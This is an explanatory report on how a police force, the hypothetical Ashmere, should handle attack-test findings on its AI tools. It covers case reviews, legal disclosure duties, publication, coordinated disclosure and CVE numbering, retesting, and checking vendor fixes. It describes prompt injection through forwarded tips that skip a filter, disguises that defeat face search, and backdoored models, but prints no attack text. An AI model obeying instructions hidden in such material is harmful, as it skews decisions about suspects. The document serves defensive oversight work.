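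Only the vendor knows all its customers, so the contract should require it to warn them. The warning doesn't need to explain the attack. A notice such as "Read forwarded tips in full until you install version 4.3" would protect another department without showing anyone how to write a hostile tip.

### Reviewing past cases

A successful attack on a test twin shows what somebody could have done, not that anybody did it. Ashmere should still review past records if the live system had the same fault, its output influenced decisions about people, and mistakes can still be corrected. At three minutes each, an analyst can reread all 480 forwarded tips in 24 hours of work. The analyst should look for hidden instructions and for any warning that the tool ranked too low for another reason.

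Some faults call for a review even if nobody has attacked the system. Ashmere's case assistant left out a threat in 10% of the runs that contained no hostile text. If detectives used it on real cases during the trial, some of their summaries are probably missing something important.

Face searches are harder to check, because 12 analysts making 15 searches a day produce about 900 a week. If the problem is a planted photo, the force can look up every candidate list that included it. If the problem is the model, the force can rerun the old probe images on the repaired version and review only the cases where the list changed. Neither method works if the force has deleted the images and lists.

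A software fault can lead to a large review of past cases even when nobody has attacked the system. In 2019 Danish authorities began to re-examine about 10,700 criminal cases after they found that police software had dropped some of the phone location data it converted into evidence. Within weeks they had released 32 prisoners.

In the United States, *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defendant and is material, meaning there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would change the outcome. A fault in the face search may be material if the match was most of the evidence against the suspect, but immaterial if officers found the stolen goods in the suspect's kitchen. Under *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the duty also covers favourable evidence that only the police know about, so it could apply to a test report in Ashmere's IT office that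 no prosecutor has seen. Many states require broader disclosure.

The *Brady* duty applies to trials, and in *District Attorney's Office v. Osborne* (2009) the Supreme Court declined to extend it to people whose convictions are final. The American Bar Association's model ethics rules partly fill this gap by requiring prosecutors to disclose new, credible and material evidence that creates a reasonable likelihood that a convicted person is innocent. Many states have adopted some version of these rules.

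In England and Wales, the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires prosecutors to disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the accused. The UK Supreme Court held in *Nunn* (2014) that police and prosecutors must also disclose material that comes to light after a conviction if it might cast doubt on the safety of that conviction.

In either country, the police shouldn't decide alone that a finding is irrelevant. Ashmere should give prosecutors the finding, the dates and the list of cases, and keep a record that it did.

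### Secrecy and publication

Police have good reasons to keep part of the report secret. The texts that fooled Ashmere's tool are ordinary sentences that anybody could copy, and other departments may keep running the old version for months. Suspects could use the disguises that beat the face search. A vendor may also refuse to allow testing if it expects every fault to become public.

But secrecy also protects the vendor from its customers and the force from people it has harmed. A defendant can't question a summary without knowing that the software sometimes drops facts, and another department can't demand a repair for a fault it doesn't know about. Secrecy also doesn't stop attackers who can find the fault themselves, since anyone can send a tip to a neighboring department and hope that it gets forwarded.

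European law tends to keep information about police AI systems secret. Vendors and public bodies must register high-risk AI in an EU database, most of which will be public. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, police systems go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access, and their entries contain less information. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks the fields that don't apply to them.

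The official reasons for confidentiality are broad. Under the European Commission's *Recital 167*, everyone who applies the AI Act should protect public and national security, the integrity of criminal proceedings, and trade secrets.

Jones and Lanneau (2025), in the Statewatch report *Automating Authority*, call the result a "silicon curtain". They note that police entries don't have to cover the data a system uses or its operating logic. They accept that police may need to hide details of a particular investigation, but want the methods available to police made public. They also obtained a document in which the European Clearing Board, a group of senior police officers, took credit for changing governments' position on compulsory publication. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) similarly argues that Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, favours trade secrecy over scrutiny.

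Jones and Lanneau are persuasive about disclosing a system's existence and purpose, since a suspect gains very little from learning that the police have face search. Their distinction is harder to apply to attack tests, because a full description of the method may be all an attacker needs. Opening the register wouldn't disclose the results of these tests anyway, because it has no field for them.

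Each national authority can see only its own country's entries in the restricted section, according to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. So if a Dutch force finds a backdoor in a face search product, the Dutch regulator can't look up which German forces use it. The Commission could look this up if asked.

Ashmere, which isn't subject to the Act, has three ways to publish. Full publication lets outsiders check the work, but it is safe only once every customer has the fix or has stopped using the product. A redacted summary is much safer, but whoever redacts it can also remove details that are embarrassing rather than dangerous. Even an honest summary can confuse readers if its totals don't match, like Flock's. A restricted annex keeps the evidence intact for people with a reason to see it, but does little good if they all work for the force or the vendor.

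A public summary with a restricted annex is probably the best arrangement. The summary should give the version, routes, trial counts, error rates and affected dates, and list everything the team didn't test. The hostile texts, disguises and exact filter settings go in the annex. The city auditor reads both and signs a statement that the summary omits only details that would help an attacker.

The force should choose the publication date before the test starts, for example 90 days after it reports the findings to the vendor. Waiting for the vendor to fix the problems could delay publication indefinitely, because a complete fix for prompt injection may never arrive.

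### Coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the affected companies privately, gives them time to repair it and then publishes. Software researchers commonly allow 45 to 90 days. For Ashmere's tip tool, the affected companies are the tool's vendor and the language model's supplier, whose other customers may have the same problem.

A police force that finds a vulnerability may have no way to report it to the supplier. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI security in their disclosure policies. Acceptance of reports was 90% for model extraction, 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaks. A force that has no contract with the supplier could find that its report is out of scope.

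Public lists of software flaws don't suit models very well either. The main one, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each flaw a number so that everyone knows which flaw they are discussing. A flaw qualifies only if it is in a product and harms confidentiality, integrity or availability.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most attacks on models don't qualify for a CVE number. For example, a model that answers thousands of queries from someone copying it is working as designed. Any model with unrestricted access could be copied this way, so a CVE number for the model would give customers nothing specific to repair. The repair should be made in the application that allowed the queries. NVIDIA's one possible exception is a deliberately poisoned model, because the backdoor is in a particular file that customers can identify and remove.

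NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in keeping them off the CVE list, but the CVE Program, which runs the list, has moved in a similar direction. The CVE Program (2025) reported in January that a survey by its AI working group had produced "surprisingly mixed results" on when to assign CVE numbers. By October, according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group had drafted guidance and emphasised that most problems arise in applications.

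Prompt injection can therefore get a number when it affects a particular product. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists one for a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, that could let an attacker use prompt injection to extract private material. Ashmere's forwarded-tip fault might also qualify, because the vendor can change the rule that skips the filter. A false hot-list entry wouldn't, because the error is in a police record and the product is working as intended.

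Even a flaw that qualifies for a CVE entry fits the format poorly, because entries usually list versions as either affected or fixed, and a repaired language model may still follow one in 20 hidden instructions.

Researchers have looked for alternatives for some time. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) considered what would happen if machine-learning flaws were given CVE numbers. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a wider category, "flaws", for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended design and scope. This would include a summary that leaves out a threat, even if no attacker caused the omission. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called for developers to support outside researchers. The paper it introduced, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed standard report forms and centres to coordinate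 reports of flaws that affect many developers.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed proposal, a working form for reporting flaws. It also compares 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Most had a structured field only for the model's name, although developers also need to know the version and how the user accessed it. There was little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw.

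The FLARE-AI form has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory, and can send one machine-readable report to several developers, security agencies and databases. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it speeds up repairs. They acknowledge that attackers might target a system that collects reports of unfixed flaws, but FLARE-AI reduces that risk by not storing reports centrally. Its recipients seem to be mainly general AI companies and security bodies, so Ashmere would still have to contact police vendors itself. A state agency that already manages access to FBI systems could perhaps act as a coordination centre for police products.

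Ashmere should keep its report to the vendor short, whatever form it uses. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, people who receive vulnerability reports described getting large numbers of duplicates, false positives and long AI-written submissions. They wanted only the detail needed to reproduce a flaw, with evidence that it was real.

### When to test again

| Trigger | Example at Ashmere | What the team reruns |
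|---|---|---|
| Model update | The vendor replaces the tip tool's language model | All the hostile texts, and a set of ordinary tips |
| New data source | The tool starts to retrieve social media posts | Write-path tests on the new source, then hostile texts sent through it |
| New tool permission | The case assistant can now search jail records | Access-rule tests, and attempts to trigger unauthorised searches |
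| New attack | Researchers publish a way round the filter | The new attack, through every route that reaches the model |

Vendors don't always announce updates, so each week Ashmere can rerun the 200 harmless tips it uses to check the twin, and count how many change category. A sudden jump from two to 30 would be a good reason to phone the vendor.

A full retest after every update is impractical when a vendor retrains its models weekly, as Flock does. An automated set of known attacks can run on every update, and human testers can return once or twice a year and after any major change.

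A force should also save the attacks it decided to tolerate. OWASP recommends this in case the context or the organisation's appetite for risk changes. A text that makes the case assistant look up a street name is harmless today, but it might matter a great deal once the assistant can search jail records.

### Checking that a fix is more than a block list

If the vendor had responded to Ashmere's 40 hostile texts by adding them to a list of forbidden phrases, none of them would have worked in a rerun, but the tool would have been almost as vulnerable as before.

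The team can test whether the vendor has repaired the fault by giving it 20 of the 40 attack texts and withholding the other 20. If the shared texts stop working but 18 of the withheld ones still succeed, the vendor has blocked the examples instead of repairing the fault. The withheld texts can be used for only one retest, because the vendor can read them in its logs afterwards. Even if all 20 fail, that is too few to show that the repair is strong.

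Withheld texts may resemble the shared ones too closely, so the testers should also write new ones after the vendor has explained the change. In the sample finding, 2 of 40 such texts worked. The testers should then look for the same mistake elsewhere. A tool that skipped its filter for signed tips might also skip it for notes analysts add or old tips it retrieves.

The team also has to send ordinary tips through the repaired system, including some that quote someone's orders, to check that the filter doesn't hold back tips from honest witnesses.

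Finally, the team should check that the repair reached the live service. To avoid sending a hostile tip to real analysts, the team can compare version numbers and settings and have the vendor confirm the change in writing.

### Signs of a weak report

Some faults in a report are visible to a reader with no technical training:

- It gives percentages without the number of attempts.
- Every attack failed, and there is no account of how long the testers tried or what they knew about the defences.
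- The list of things the team didn't test is missing or empty.
- The retest used the same examples as the original test.
- A general security certificate stands in for tests of poisoning, extraction or injection.
- It has a severity label for each fault but no description of what could happen to a person.

The IJIS Institute's *Publications* page lists an August 2026 guide to evaluating security evidence from companies that sell online software to police and courts.

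Vendor control is harder to spot. A vendor may pay for the test, choose what it covers, see the draft first and ask for changes. This doesn't make the findings false, and a vendor should have a chance to correct factual errors. But a reader who doesn't know about the vendor's role can't tell whether the testers found no fault in the training data or weren't allowed to examine it.

The testers should state who paid them, who set the scope, which requests for access the vendor refused, and who could change the report's wording. If the vendor disputes a finding, the report should keep the original text and print the vendor's reply beside it. The auditor can ask for the first draft and compare it with the final one. If "37 of 40 hostile tips" in the draft has become "a limited number of cases", the auditor should ask who changed it.
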